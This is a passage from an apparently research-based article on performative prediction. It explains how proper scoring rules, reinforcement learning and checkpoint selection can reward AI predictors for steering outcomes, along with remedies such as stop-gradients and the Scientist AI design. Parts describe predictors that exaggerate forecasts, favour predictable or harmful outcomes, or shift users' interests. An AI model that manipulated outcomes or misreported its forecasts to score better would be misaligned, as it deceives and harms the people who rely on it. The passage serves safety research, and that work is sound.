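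2. If the forecaster announces p and the true probability is q, the expected penalty is a straight line in q. The line touches H at q = p, and because the score is proper it lies above H everywhere else. So it is the tangent to H at p, and the expected penalty is H(p) + H′(p)(q − p).
3. Now let the announcement affect the outcome, so that q = f(p). The derivative with respect to p is H″(p)(f(p) − p) + H′(p)f′(p).
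4. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this derivative is zero there, so p − f(p) = f′(p) · H′(p)/H″(p).

The error is thus the slope of the reaction map times a factor whose form depends only on the scoring rule. The factor is p − ½ for the Brier score and p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)) for the log score. Both are positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below.

This also gives the direction of the error. The report is further from 50 percent than the true probability is when the forecast is self-fulfilling, and closer to 50 percent when it is self-defeating. In the traffic example, where f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p and the honest answer is 40 percent, the Brier maximiser announces 42.5 percent, and the true chance of a jam falls to 38.75 percent. This lowers the expected penalty only slightly, from 0.24 to about 0.239.

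An honest report is optimal only if the right-hand side in step 4 is zero. This requires either that the reaction map is flat at the fixed point or that the fixed point lies where H is flat, which for the Brier and log scores is at 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a smooth reaction map drawn at random has zero probability of meeting either condition, provided the distribution does not concentrate on particular combinations of value and slope. Their result covers any finite number of outcomes.

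The theorem's "almost never" doesn't measure the size of the error, which can be negligible. The theorem also excludes reports of exactly 0 or 1, which can be both true and optimal if making the report guarantees the predicted outcome. Real reaction maps are not random draws either. For example, a forecast that nobody reads has a perfectly flat one.

A fixed point at exactly 50 percent doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5). The derivative is zero at the honest report, but under the Brier score this is the worst report available. Announcing 100 percent makes the true chance 80 percent and cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.20. (Announcing zero does equally well, with a true chance of 20 percent.)

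No strictly proper score avoids this problem for every reaction map. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any such score and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction map whose only fixed point is p* but for which another report scores better. This can happen even if the map's slope is below 1 everywhere, so that a change in the report moves the actual probability by a smaller amount.

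The proof starts with the case f(p) = p, in which every announcement comes true. H is strictly concave, so some other announcement p′ has a lower expected penalty than p*. The proof then reduces the slope slightly while keeping p* fixed, so that f(p) = p* + s(p − p*) with s just below 1. Now only p* comes true, but the expected penalty for p′ has changed so little that it is still lower than the penalty for p*. With the Brier score and a fixed point at 0.6, announcing 100 percent has an expected penalty of 0.4(1 − s), which is less than the 0.24 for announcing the fixed point whenever the slope is above 0.4.

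Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for forecasts that influence which of two situations arises. The event has a fixed chance in each situation but is harder to predict in one of them. If the harder situation follows whenever the forecast is close to correct, the forecaster scores better by being wrong. They show that essentially every ordinary scoring rule has this problem, even though a correct forecast exists in all the cases they consider.

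### How large the error can get

The formula in step 4 also limits the damage. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the error of the best report is at most L times the largest value of the score's factor. This holds for reports of 0 and 1 as well. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* works out the bounds for single probabilities:

- Under the Brier score, the error is at most L/2.
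- Under the log score, it is at most about 0.22L.

With L = 0.1, the report is off by at most 5 percentage points under the Brier score and about 2 under the log score. Knowing a bound on the slope is therefore enough to limit how dishonest the report can be, even if the rest of the map is unknown.

The report can be farther from the fixed point p* than from the true probability f(p). Since f(p) lies within L|p − p*| of p*, the report is at most 1/(1 − L) times as far from p* as from f(p), provided L is below 1. At a slope of one half, this factor is 2. In the fundraising example, the log score's report is 11.2 points from the truth and 22.4 from the fixed point, and both distances are almost at their upper bounds. For the Brier score, the bounds are 25 and 50 points, and the actual distances are 20 and 40.

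The next table keeps the fixed point at 60 percent and varies the slope of a straight-line map.

| Slope | Brier report | True chance | Log report | True chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 88% | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 99.1% | 95.2% |

With weak influence, the two scores lead to nearly the same small exaggeration. As influence strengthens, the error first grows and then shrinks, because the true chance ends up moving almost all the way to the report. Under the Brier score, a check of the predictor's record would easily expose the exaggeration at a slope of 0.5, where a fifth of the forecasts it makes with certainty are wrong. At a slope of 0.9, only one in 25 is wrong, although the report has moved the true chance 36 points away from the only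 honest answer.

As the slope approaches 1, no strictly proper score gives a useful bound on the report's distance from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the proof with a map that is f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80 percent and stays at 80 percent above that. The only accurate forecast is 80 percent. Under the Brier score, however, the best report is zero. The event then happens 2.4 percent of the time, so the report is almost accurate, but the event would have happened 80 percent of the time if the predictor had reported the fixed point.

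A small error can also be serious when the event is rare. Suppose the honest answer is 1 percent and the slope is again one half. A predictor that maximises the log score would announce about 0.13 percent, while the true chance would be about 0.57 percent. The gap is less than half a percentage point, but the true chance is more than four times the forecast. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* therefore also measures errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and finds that they remain high for fixed points near 0 and 1. These errors are finite under the log score, but a predictor that maximises the Brier score often announces exactly 0 or 1, which makes the error in log-odds infinite.

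### Simulations

The bounds describe the worst case, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the size of the errors for straight-line reaction maps. For two outcomes, they tried slopes from 0 to 1 with fixed points anywhere in the range. At slopes up to one half, the worst error they found equalled the bound. At steeper slopes it fell (see the table). Large errors occurred in quite different parts of the range, including some where the forecast had little influence.

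They then studied forecasts over five outcomes. A linear map of this kind consists of five lists of probabilities, one for each outcome the predictor might announce with certainty. Any other forecast leads to a mixture of these lists, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They drew each list uniformly at random and computed the report with the best Brier score. They dropped 52 of the 1,000 random maps because each took more than two minutes to solve, leaving 948.

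The mean distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, and the mean distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.152. These are Euclidean distances between lists of five probabilities. If the whole error lay in a swap between two outcomes, a distance of 0.1 would mean that one was about 7 points too high and the other 7 points too low. The spread was wide:

| Distance from the report to | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
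| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the true probabilities | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| the fixed point | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

The error correlated fairly weakly with the strength of the map's influence, at about 0.31. It correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from equal probability for all five outcomes, and tended to be larger when that distance was greater. This fits the two-outcome formula, in which the Brier score's factor grows with the distance from 50 percent.

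The general bound was also much looser than with two outcomes, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. A version based on how far the report itself is from equal probabilities was tighter, exceeding the error by 0.064. But computing this version requires the predictor's report, so it is more useful for judging a forecast than for choosing how to train the forecaster.

The simulations show that the theorem isn't just about tiny deviations, since errors above 5 or 10 percent are common in ordinary-looking linear examples. But 0.100 shouldn't be read as an estimate for deployed predictors. The simulations draw the five lists independently, so different announcements lead to quite unrelated outcomes, and few real forecasts have that much influence. Real reactions are also rarely linear. The simulated predictor has the exact map and finds the best report by numerical search, whereas a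 trained model may do neither.

### The preference for extreme fixed points

If a reaction map has several fixed points, a proper score rewards some more than others, so even a predictor restricted to true forecasts would have an incentive to report the higher-scoring ones.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves this for two outcomes in two steps. The first step keeps the announcement at a fixed point p and moves the true probability to another fixed point p′. The expected penalty is linear in the true probability, so in at least one direction it doesn't rise. The second step changes the announcement from p to p′, which lowers the expected penalty because the score is strictly proper. So either every fixed point above p or every fixed point below p scores better than p.

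A fixed point between two others can therefore never score highest. With more than two outcomes, the same is true of any fixed point that is a weighted average of others. The expected score of an honest forecast is convex, so at least one of those others must score higher.

In the bank-run example, an honest prediction p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at the fixed points of 10 and 90 percent and 0.24 at 60 percent. A score-maximising predictor restricted to honest answers would therefore report either 10 or 90 percent, which score equally well.

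Allowing false reports breaks the tie. If the predictor announces that a run is certain, the true probability rises to 94.6 percent and the expected penalty is 0.054. Its best report at the calm end is about 3 percent, which makes the true probability about 8 percent and the expected penalty 0.078. Exaggeration reduces the penalty more at the upper end because readers react more strongly there, so a predictor maximising its Brier score announces that a run is certain. Under the log score, the predictor would announce about 97.3 percent, and the true probability would be about 93.7 percent.

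The Brier and log scores treat the two outcomes alike, so among honest forecasts the one closest to 0 or 1 gets the best expected score. Other proper scores favour a particular outcome. Suppose a forecaster gets the usual Brier penalty and also a bonus of one point whenever the event happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome still does best by being honest. But the bonus can decide which outcome a powerful forecaster brings about. An honest forecast of p now has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) − p, or −p², so the highest fixed point scores best. Paying the bonus when the event does *not* happen makes the lowest fixed point score best instead.

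The post describes both kinds of preference as dangerous in advanced AI. The danger of making the world more predictable, according to the post, is that a world where people are dead or controlled by an AI may be among the most predictable. The bank-run calculation isn't evidence about how likely that is, but it does show that the score gives the predictor no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one that is equally easy to predict.

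### Manipulation under threat of audit

One might hope to deter false reports by punishing them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a similar model with two outcomes. The event has some probability p₀ before anyone makes a forecast. In what Chan calls the drift model, the forecast p then pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)p₀

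Setting α = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.6 gives the fundraising example. An audit exposes a misreport with probability (q/2)(p − p₀)², so larger misreports are more likely to be exposed, and the forecaster incurs a penalty c if exposed. Under the Brier score, the best report is then 0.6 + 0.1/(qc), capped at 1.

If qc is 0.25 or less, the forecaster still announces 100 percent. At qc = 1, the report falls to 70 percent and the true probability to 65 percent. At qc = 10, the forecaster announces 61 percent. Heavier penalties bring the report arbitrarily close to 60 percent, but it never reaches 60.

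The reason is that the risk of exposure grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from steering grows in proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore gains the predictor more than it adds to the expected fine. Chan proves this for every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, and for every p₀ except 0, 50 and 100 percent.

Chan's second model covers self-defeating forecasts. A confident prediction pulls the event's probability back towards 50 percent, as when supporters of an apparently certain winner stay at home on election day. Chan finds numerically that the forecaster now reports a probability less extreme than p₀.

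Chan, however, counts a report as honest if it states the undisturbed probability p₀, which is generally not a fixed point in this model. If p₀ is 80 percent, announcing 80 percent makes the true chance 69.2 percent, so a report that is honest in Chan's sense misleads anyone who relies on it. The self-consistent forecast is about 73.4 percent. Without audits, the Brier maximiser's report is neither honest in Chan's sense nor self-consistent, because it announces about 68.1 percent and the true chance becomes about 76 percent.

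Chan also compared the Brier and log scores with a third proper score, the spherical score. None produced the most honest reports for every p₀ in the drift model. In the second model the log score did worst, although it has the better bound in the fundraising example. So a developer who doesn't know how people will react can't choose among the standard scores on this evidence alone.

Audits do restore honesty in Chan's model if the forecaster gets a fixed payment instead of a score, because the only remaining incentive is to avoid the fine. But the auditor must be able to measure how far a report is from p₀, and someone who could do that reliably would hardly need the forecast. Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

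## Telling which target a training procedure pursues

In the fundraising example, a predictor that maximises its Brier score announces 100 percent, while repeated retraining settles at the honest 60 percent. Developers rarely choose between these two targets deliberately, but they can tell which one their training procedure pursues by checking whether any step credits a forecast for changing the outcome.

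### Two gradients

Gradient descent adjusts a forecast in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the penalty. A developer can calculate that direction in two ways. The first takes the outcome as given. The Brier penalty then changes at a rate of −2(1 − p) if the event happened and 2p if it did not. The average over the outcomes that follow the announcement p is

f(p) · [−2(1 − p)] + (1 − f(p)) · 2p = 2(p − f(p))

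The second way averages the penalty before differentiating it. The average penalty is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², and because p also appears inside f, its gradient is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

With the outcome held fixed, the gradient of the average penalty is zero exactly when f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for any number of outcomes and any smooth proper score with enough curvature. The gradient of the full average penalty has an extra term that gives credit for moving the outcome: the slope of the reaction map times the difference between the two possible penalties. This term is usually not zero at a fixed point.

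In the fundraising example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The gradient with the outcome held fixed is p − 0.6, so training on it stops at 60 percent. The full gradient is −0.1 at every forecast, so training on it raises the forecast until it reaches 100 percent.

Programmers call the fixed-outcome version a *stop-gradient*, after an operation in machine learning software that leaves a number unchanged but treats its derivative as zero. Training on recorded outcomes has this effect automatically, because a recorded outcome is a 0 or a 1 and the software has no formula connecting it to the forecast.

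Training doesn't necessarily settle where the gradient is zero, as the bank run's fixed point at 60 percent showed. The two gradients can also lead in opposite directions from the same start. If the newspaper begins at 55 percent, small steps with the outcome held fixed lower the forecast to 10 percent. The full gradient raises it to 100 percent, because its dividing line is at about 51.6 percent instead of 60.

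A training procedure can follow the full gradient without anyone knowing f. Policy-gradient methods, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, try announcements at random and make the ones that score well more likely. In the fundraising example, announcements of 100 percent score best on average, so training shifts towards them. Q-learning, another standard method, estimates the score of each announcement and picks the highest, so it also ends up announcing 100 percent.

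### A game whose equilibria are fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference using a game between two players. The forecaster chooses the forecast p, and the estimator chooses q, an estimate of the event's true probability. The forecaster is scored as if q were the true probability, and the estimator is scored as if f(p) were.

Under a strictly proper score, the forecaster's best choice is p = q and the estimator's is q = f(p). When both hold, neither can improve by changing only their own choice, so the game's equilibria are exactly the fixed points, where p = f(p). If the fundraising forecaster starts at 100 percent, the estimator chooses 80, the forecaster moves to 80, the estimator chooses 70, and they approach 60 percent, as retraining does.

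The forecaster's best report depends on the order of moves. If it must commit first and knows that the estimator will answer f(p), its best choice is the score-maximising report, 100 percent.

The players could be parts of the same predictor. Treutlein and Hudson suggest in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that one part might update the predictor's beliefs while another turns those beliefs into an answer. Such a predictor could reach a fixed point while answering a single question, without retraining.

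### Regret and prediction markets

Oesterheld and colleagues give two further settings that lead to fixed points. One uses regret, the difference between a forecaster's score and a rival's. Their rival is unusually well informed, since it sees each announcement p and knows f(p). It can make a different forecast every round, but its score comes from the outcomes that the original announcement produced, so its best forecast is f(p).

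Average regret goes to zero if and only if the average distance between the forecast p and f(p) does, provided the reaction map f and the scores are continuous and the scores don't vary too wildly. Even when average regret goes to zero, the forecasts need not converge and could jump between fixed points forever.

This standard is stricter than the no-regret condition of Farina and Perdomo, whose rival must stick to one model. The newspaper's mixture of 5 and 95 percent forecasts meets their condition, but a rival who could adapt each round would answer 8.5 and 92.8 percent and do better. Scoring the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused can also reverse the target, because only a score-maximising forecaster could then achieve zero regret. Anyone who relies on a no-regret guarantee should therefore check whether it scores the rival on those outcomes or on the ones that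 actually occurred.

The other setting is a simplified prediction market. Each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes the weighted average, and people react to that average. Each trader's score depends on their own forecast, so a trader with little weight gains almost nothing by trying to move the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a trader's error in equilibrium is at most their weight times the bound for a single forecaster.

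For the fundraising campaign under the Brier score, the equilibrium forecast with equally weighted traders works out as follows:

| Traders | Forecast | True chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| 100 | 60.1% | 60.1% |

The result assumes that all traders know the reaction map and forecast only once. It fails if one trader has a large weight, in which case the small traders' forecasts can be more accurate than the market's. A developer could not get the same protection by training a hundred copies of a model on their combined score, because together the copies would still gain from moving the outcome.

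### Checking a training procedure

A developer can go through every step that updates a model or chooses between models and ask three questions:

1. Could anyone have acted on the model's forecast, or on an earlier version's forecast, before the outcome occurred?
2. If so, does the update treat the outcome as a fixed number, or does it make announcements more likely because they scored well?
3. When developers choose between models, does each candidate's score come from outcomes that the candidate itself influenced?

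The common procedures then compare as follows:

| Procedure | Credit for moving the outcome | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on past data that no forecast affected | None | Accuracy on those data |
| Gradient descent on outcomes after deployment | None, if the update holds the outcome fixed | A fixed point, if training settles |
| Reinforcement learning on the realised score | Yes, if forecasts can affect outcomes | The score-maximising report |
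| Choosing checkpoints or hyperparameters by deployed error | Yes, if each candidate affects its own test data | The best-scoring candidate |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training, and hyperparameters are settings such as the size of each training step.

The label "reinforcement learning" doesn't establish which target a procedure pursues. A developer might use it to train a forecaster on questions whose answers are already known. The model's forecasts can't change those answers, so the realised score rewards only accuracy. Data labelled "past data" may contain reactions to an earlier version's forecasts, and training on it is then a round of repeated retraining. The same questions apply when the outcome is the verdict of an overseer who has consulted the model.

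Reinforcement learning on new questions can also avoid giving credit for influence. Oesterheld and colleagues point to *decoupled approval*, a method that independently draws the action to take and the query to evaluate. For forecasts, a developer could draw two announcements independently, publish one, and score the other against the outcome. The scored announcement had no effect on the outcome, so it can earn credit only for accuracy.

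Choosing a checkpoint by its deployed error rewards influence on the outcome, even if every training update held the outcome fixed. This is easy to overlook because the choice happens outside the training loop. Suppose the fundraising developers have one checkpoint that announces 60 percent and another that announces 80. On outcomes collected under the 60 percent forecast, their expected Brier penalties are 0.24 and 0.28, so the developers would choose the first. If they instead deploy each checkpoint to a separate campaign, the penalties are 0.24 and 0.22, so they would choose the second, even though its forecast is too high.

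### An experiment on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such a selection step could change what a model learns. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. The incentive still exists, so a change to the training procedure could reveal it.

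In the first test, a predictor forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The right forecast is zero for both. However, a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. A predictor can therefore accept a larger error now to make a later prediction easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choices. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages minus half a point. The training algorithm counts only the current round's reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

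Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best and randomly changes every learner's settings. With large populations, the learners often failed by accepting worse results now for better ones later, even though each learner's own updates still didn't account for future results. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both increased the failure rate.

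Selection caused failures even when it happened after every step, before later gains could accumulate. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it looks better than its rivals. To test the role of this correlation, they ran Q-learning without selection between learners and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Q-learning averages the reward for each action over the situations in which it took that action, and cooperation often followed earlier cooperation.

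*Scheming AIs* (2023) cites this result as an example of how training can create surprising incentives to look beyond the current episode. It also notes that training a language model to predict one token encourages computation that helps predict later tokens. Training on a fixed text still does not reward the model for changing what comes next, but this effect is a reason not to assume that each prediction is a separate problem.

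Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and by more. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user. Among equally accurate models, those trained with population-based training caused more change only once accuracy passed 60 percent, so weaker models apparently could not exploit the incentive to change users.

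Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices present performance, the benefit goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. In the two small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation.

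The experiments show that adding selection between models can change behaviour even when the performance measure stays the same. They are weaker evidence about a single choice between a few finished checkpoints, because population-based training selects repeatedly and copies the winners' parameters, and the learners in the two small tests had only one or two parameters. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models to examine their behaviour, but doesn't replicate the comparison of training algorithms.

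### What a trained predictor may do internally

Training on past data doesn't reward a network for influence, but it also doesn't teach it how to answer when people react to its answers. Several predictors can fit the same history equally well and disagree after deployment. In the traffic example, a predictor that assumes drivers expect no jam would announce 60 percent, one that looks for a self-consistent answer would announce 40 percent, and one that maximises its Brier score would announce 42.5 percent.

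In a separate post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it predicts. They consider such a predictor ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

Even a consequence-blind predictor might find fixed points. It could have an accurate model of the computer it runs on without recognising that computer as itself. To predict the world, it would then predict that computer's answer, which depends on another prediction, and so on. It might resolve this recursion by giving a self-consistent answer. Hudson and Treutlein find this worrying because nobody knows which answer it would reach, though they think such a predictor could be safer than one that chooses its answer to serve a goal.

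The same disagreement came up on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, starting with Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful prediction machine. Two days later, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine probably wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered $100 for a good objection. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that device like any other object. Maxwell compared the machine to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work.

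One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that a network would be needlessly complicated if it stored its method of prediction twice, once as working machinery and once as a fact about the world. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both and so, in effect, identify with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that training data are rarely about the network being trained, so there would usually be no second copy to merge.

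Another commenter thought the answer depended on whether predictions affect the data used to judge them. If they do, training will favour models that find fixed points, because those models' predictions come true. A model trained only on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

Demski gave an example in which nobody searches for a fixed point. Someone who often does what the machine predicts keeps asking it what they will do next. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next prediction reinforces that pattern.

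In a follow-up post, Maxwell accepted that a machine could reach fixed points without any information about itself. It could do so by treating some predictor as always right and revising its predicted future until that predictor's forecast matches what happens next in it. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts could also reach fixed points. A developer therefore can't rule out self-fulfilling answers just by keeping information about the model out of its training data.

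These arguments are about what networks might learn and don't show how often each kind of predictor arises. Treutlein and Hudson add that even a procedure with the right incentives may produce a model that pursues a different objective on new questions.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset. To rule out credit for influence, the design forbids any part of training from rewarding, penalising or selecting a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as observed ones, and it explicitly forbids choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment.

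The Predictor can still learn about its own influence. Bengio and colleagues want it to answer questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the system announces 30 percent?" It learns the reaction map this way, while separate code decides what to announce. That code looks for a self-consistent forecast and, if there are several, chooses among them by criteria that people can inspect. Observations made after deployment can be used in a later training run, but the current version gets no reward for having caused them.

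They also propose a formal version of the requirement, based on symmetry. Suppose a point on a line steps left or right, and it steps right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25 and 75 percent. Every announcement in that range is true, so accuracy alone doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the point. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. It therefore can't drive the point towards +5 from both sides, but it can still drive it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

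A partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so they require this symmetry of the training process, not of every version it produces. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to verify from a model's answers. They also suggest a stop-gradient to keep errors in predictions about the future from changing the beliefs that explain past data, but they haven't shown that this meets the formal requirement.

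One objection is that a sufficiently capable predictor might become an agent anyway, by learning to make the world easier to predict or by acquiring goals during training that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting consequences is different from being selected for causing them. Without a signal that favours particular consequences, training does not directly select for the rare predictors that would bring about a given harm.

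They also argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, including repeated underestimates of danger by the safety checks. If, before training, dangerous predictors make up at most a share R of the predictors at any level of training loss, and training can multiply that share by at most C, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

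The bound is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but they don't measure either in a working system. Their argument for a small R also covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A trusted newspaper might start a bank run with one forecast, and publishing that forecast could make it true. In such a case, safety depends much more on the code that chooses between self-consistent answers.

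## Choosing a scoring rule that keeps honesty optimal

Some developers will reward a predictor for its realised score anyway, perhaps because they only have live questions. This rewards the predictor for moving the outcome, but the developer can still choose a different scoring rule. No strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for every reaction map. For yes-or-no questions, however, a suitable rule can bring the optimal report as close to honesty as the developer likes.

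### Exponential scores for yes-or-no questions

The best report differs from the true probability by the slope of the reaction map times a factor that depends only on the score. That factor is at most 0.5 for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the log score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any bound L on the slope and any tolerance ε, some proper score keeps the best report within ε of the true probability. If L is below 1, some proper score also keeps the best report within ε of the only fixed point.

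Their proof uses an exponential scoring rule. It is easier to write as a reward, so higher is better here, and the developer chooses the constant K:

| Outcome | Reward for announcing p |
| --- | --- |
| The event happens | e^(Kp) · (1 − p + 1/K) |
| It does not | e^(Kp) · (1/K − p) |

1. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is e^(Kp) · (q − p + 1/K). Its derivative with respect to p is K · e^(Kp) · (q − p), which is positive below q and negative above it. The score is therefore strictly proper.
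2. If the announcement affects the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the derivative is e^(Kp) · [K(f(p) − p) + f′(p)].
3. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 the derivative is zero, so p − f(p) = f′(p)/K.

The error is therefore at most L/K, including for reports of 0 and 1. Setting K = L/ε keeps the error within ε. To keep the report within ε of the fixed point, the developer needs K = L/((1 − L)ε).

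*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes a trader who overpays for new contracts to raise the value of earlier ones. The exponential score weakens this incentive because the number of contracts on offer grows so fast as the price rises that the new ones soon outweigh the old. With K = 50, each one-percentage-point rise in the price adds about 65 percent to the trader's holding.

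### What the accuracy costs

The trader's holding is also the stake, which is the difference between the reward if the event happens and the reward if it does not. The stake equals e^(Kp), so it differs greatly between low and high probabilities. The next table uses the fundraising example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, where the honest report is 60 percent. Its last two columns show how much the same small misreport reduces the expected reward at different true probabilities.

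| K | Best report | True chance | Cost at 67% relative to 50% | Cost at 75% relative to 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 70% | 65% | 5 times | 150 times |
| 25 | 64% | 62% | 65 times | 270,000 times |
| 50 | 62% | 61% | 4,200 times | 72 billion times |

Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a score impractical. Nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained on this score might predict much worse near one half, because errors there would hardly affect its reward.

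They also prove that every proper score with such a guarantee has this defect. Suppose a score keeps the error below ε for every reaction map with slope up to L. Then take a range of probabilities of width w and compare the cost of the same misreport, by 4ε/(L + 1), across the range. The highest cost is at least

L/(2L + 6) · [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)w/(8ε) − 5/2)

times the lowest. The proof considers self-defeating forecasts. Shading such a forecast down makes the event more likely, which pays in proportion to the stake. To deter this everywhere, the stake has to grow by a fixed proportion over every short interval, and the increases compound.

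This lower bound is weak at moderate accuracy. With L = 0.5 and probabilities between 25 and 75 percent, it requires no difference in penalty for an error of one point, a ratio of about 4 for half a point, and a ratio of at least 650 million for a tenth of a point. It therefore leaves room for gentler scores than the one in the table, such as one with the stake sinh(K(p − ½)), which is zero at 50 percent and grows exponentially in size towards both ends. The error is still at most L/K. With K = 50, this score penalises a small misreport equally at 25 and 75 percent, but about 134,000 times as heavily there as at 50 percent, which is still far too unequal for most purposes.

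The ordinary log score is enough when influence is weak, since it keeps the error to about 2 points if the slope is at most 0.1. The approach becomes unworkable when influence is very strong. At a slope of 0.9, staying within one point of the fixed point takes K = 900, which makes the penalty for a misreport at two thirds more than 10⁶⁵ times the penalty for one at one half. The developer must also know a bound on the slope before choosing K.

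Even an exponential score that keeps forecasts almost honest strongly rewards one outcome over the other. An honest forecast of p earns e^(Kp)/K, which rises steeply with p, so the predictor scores higher when the event is more likely. In the bank-run example with K = 50, it announces about 92.7 percent, and the true chance of a run is then 91.6 percent. Under the mirror-image score, with p replaced by 1 − p and the outcomes swapped, it announces about 8.9 percent, and the true chance is 9.6 percent. Both forecasts are accurate to about one percentage point, but the developer's choice of score determines whether the bank will probably fail.

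### Three or more outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for any bound L above zero. As L shrinks, the unavoidable error shrinks no faster than in proportion to L.

The proof is geometric and represents a forecast over three outcomes as a point in a triangle. The height above each point is the expected reward for an honest forecast there. For a strictly proper score, these heights form a bowl, and its contour lines join honest forecasts with equal expected rewards. If the predictor announces one point and the truth is another, its expected reward is the height, at the true point, of the plane that touches the bowl at the announced point.

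With two outcomes, the triangle shrinks to a line, and a forecast can only move up or down the bowl. In a triangle it can also move sideways, along a contour. The proof builds a reaction map that rewards such a sideways misreport:

1. Draw a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and find its highest point. The contour through that point encloses the circle and touches it there, so it can't turn sharply nearby.
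2. Let the true probabilities start slightly downhill from that point. Whenever the forecast moves sideways along the contour, the true probabilities move uphill, at a rate within the bound L.
3. As long as the forecast is nearly accurate, the truth never gets above the chosen point, so the reward never exceeds the honest reward there.
4. A forecast further along the contour pushes the truth above that point. The contour has barely turned, so the misreport costs less than the climb gains.

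Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because the penalty for misreporting and the gain from it both grow in proportion to the steepness. A sharply bending contour would deter sideways misreports, but a contour around a circle of fixed size can't bend sharply everywhere.

In a three-way election, for example, the predictor might expect a higher score when candidate A is likely to win. It could then misstate how the remaining probability splits between B and C if doing so would move voters to A. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate doesn't remove this incentive if the predictor receives the total reward and its probabilities must add up to 1. The sum of the separate scores is still a proper score for the three-way forecast, so the theorem still applies.

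For small L, the theorem's proof rules out only errors below about 0.013L, while the Brier score guarantees an error of at most 0.82L (both are Euclidean distances between lists of three probabilities). A score much better than Brier may therefore exist for three outcomes.

### When the forecast decides which situation arises

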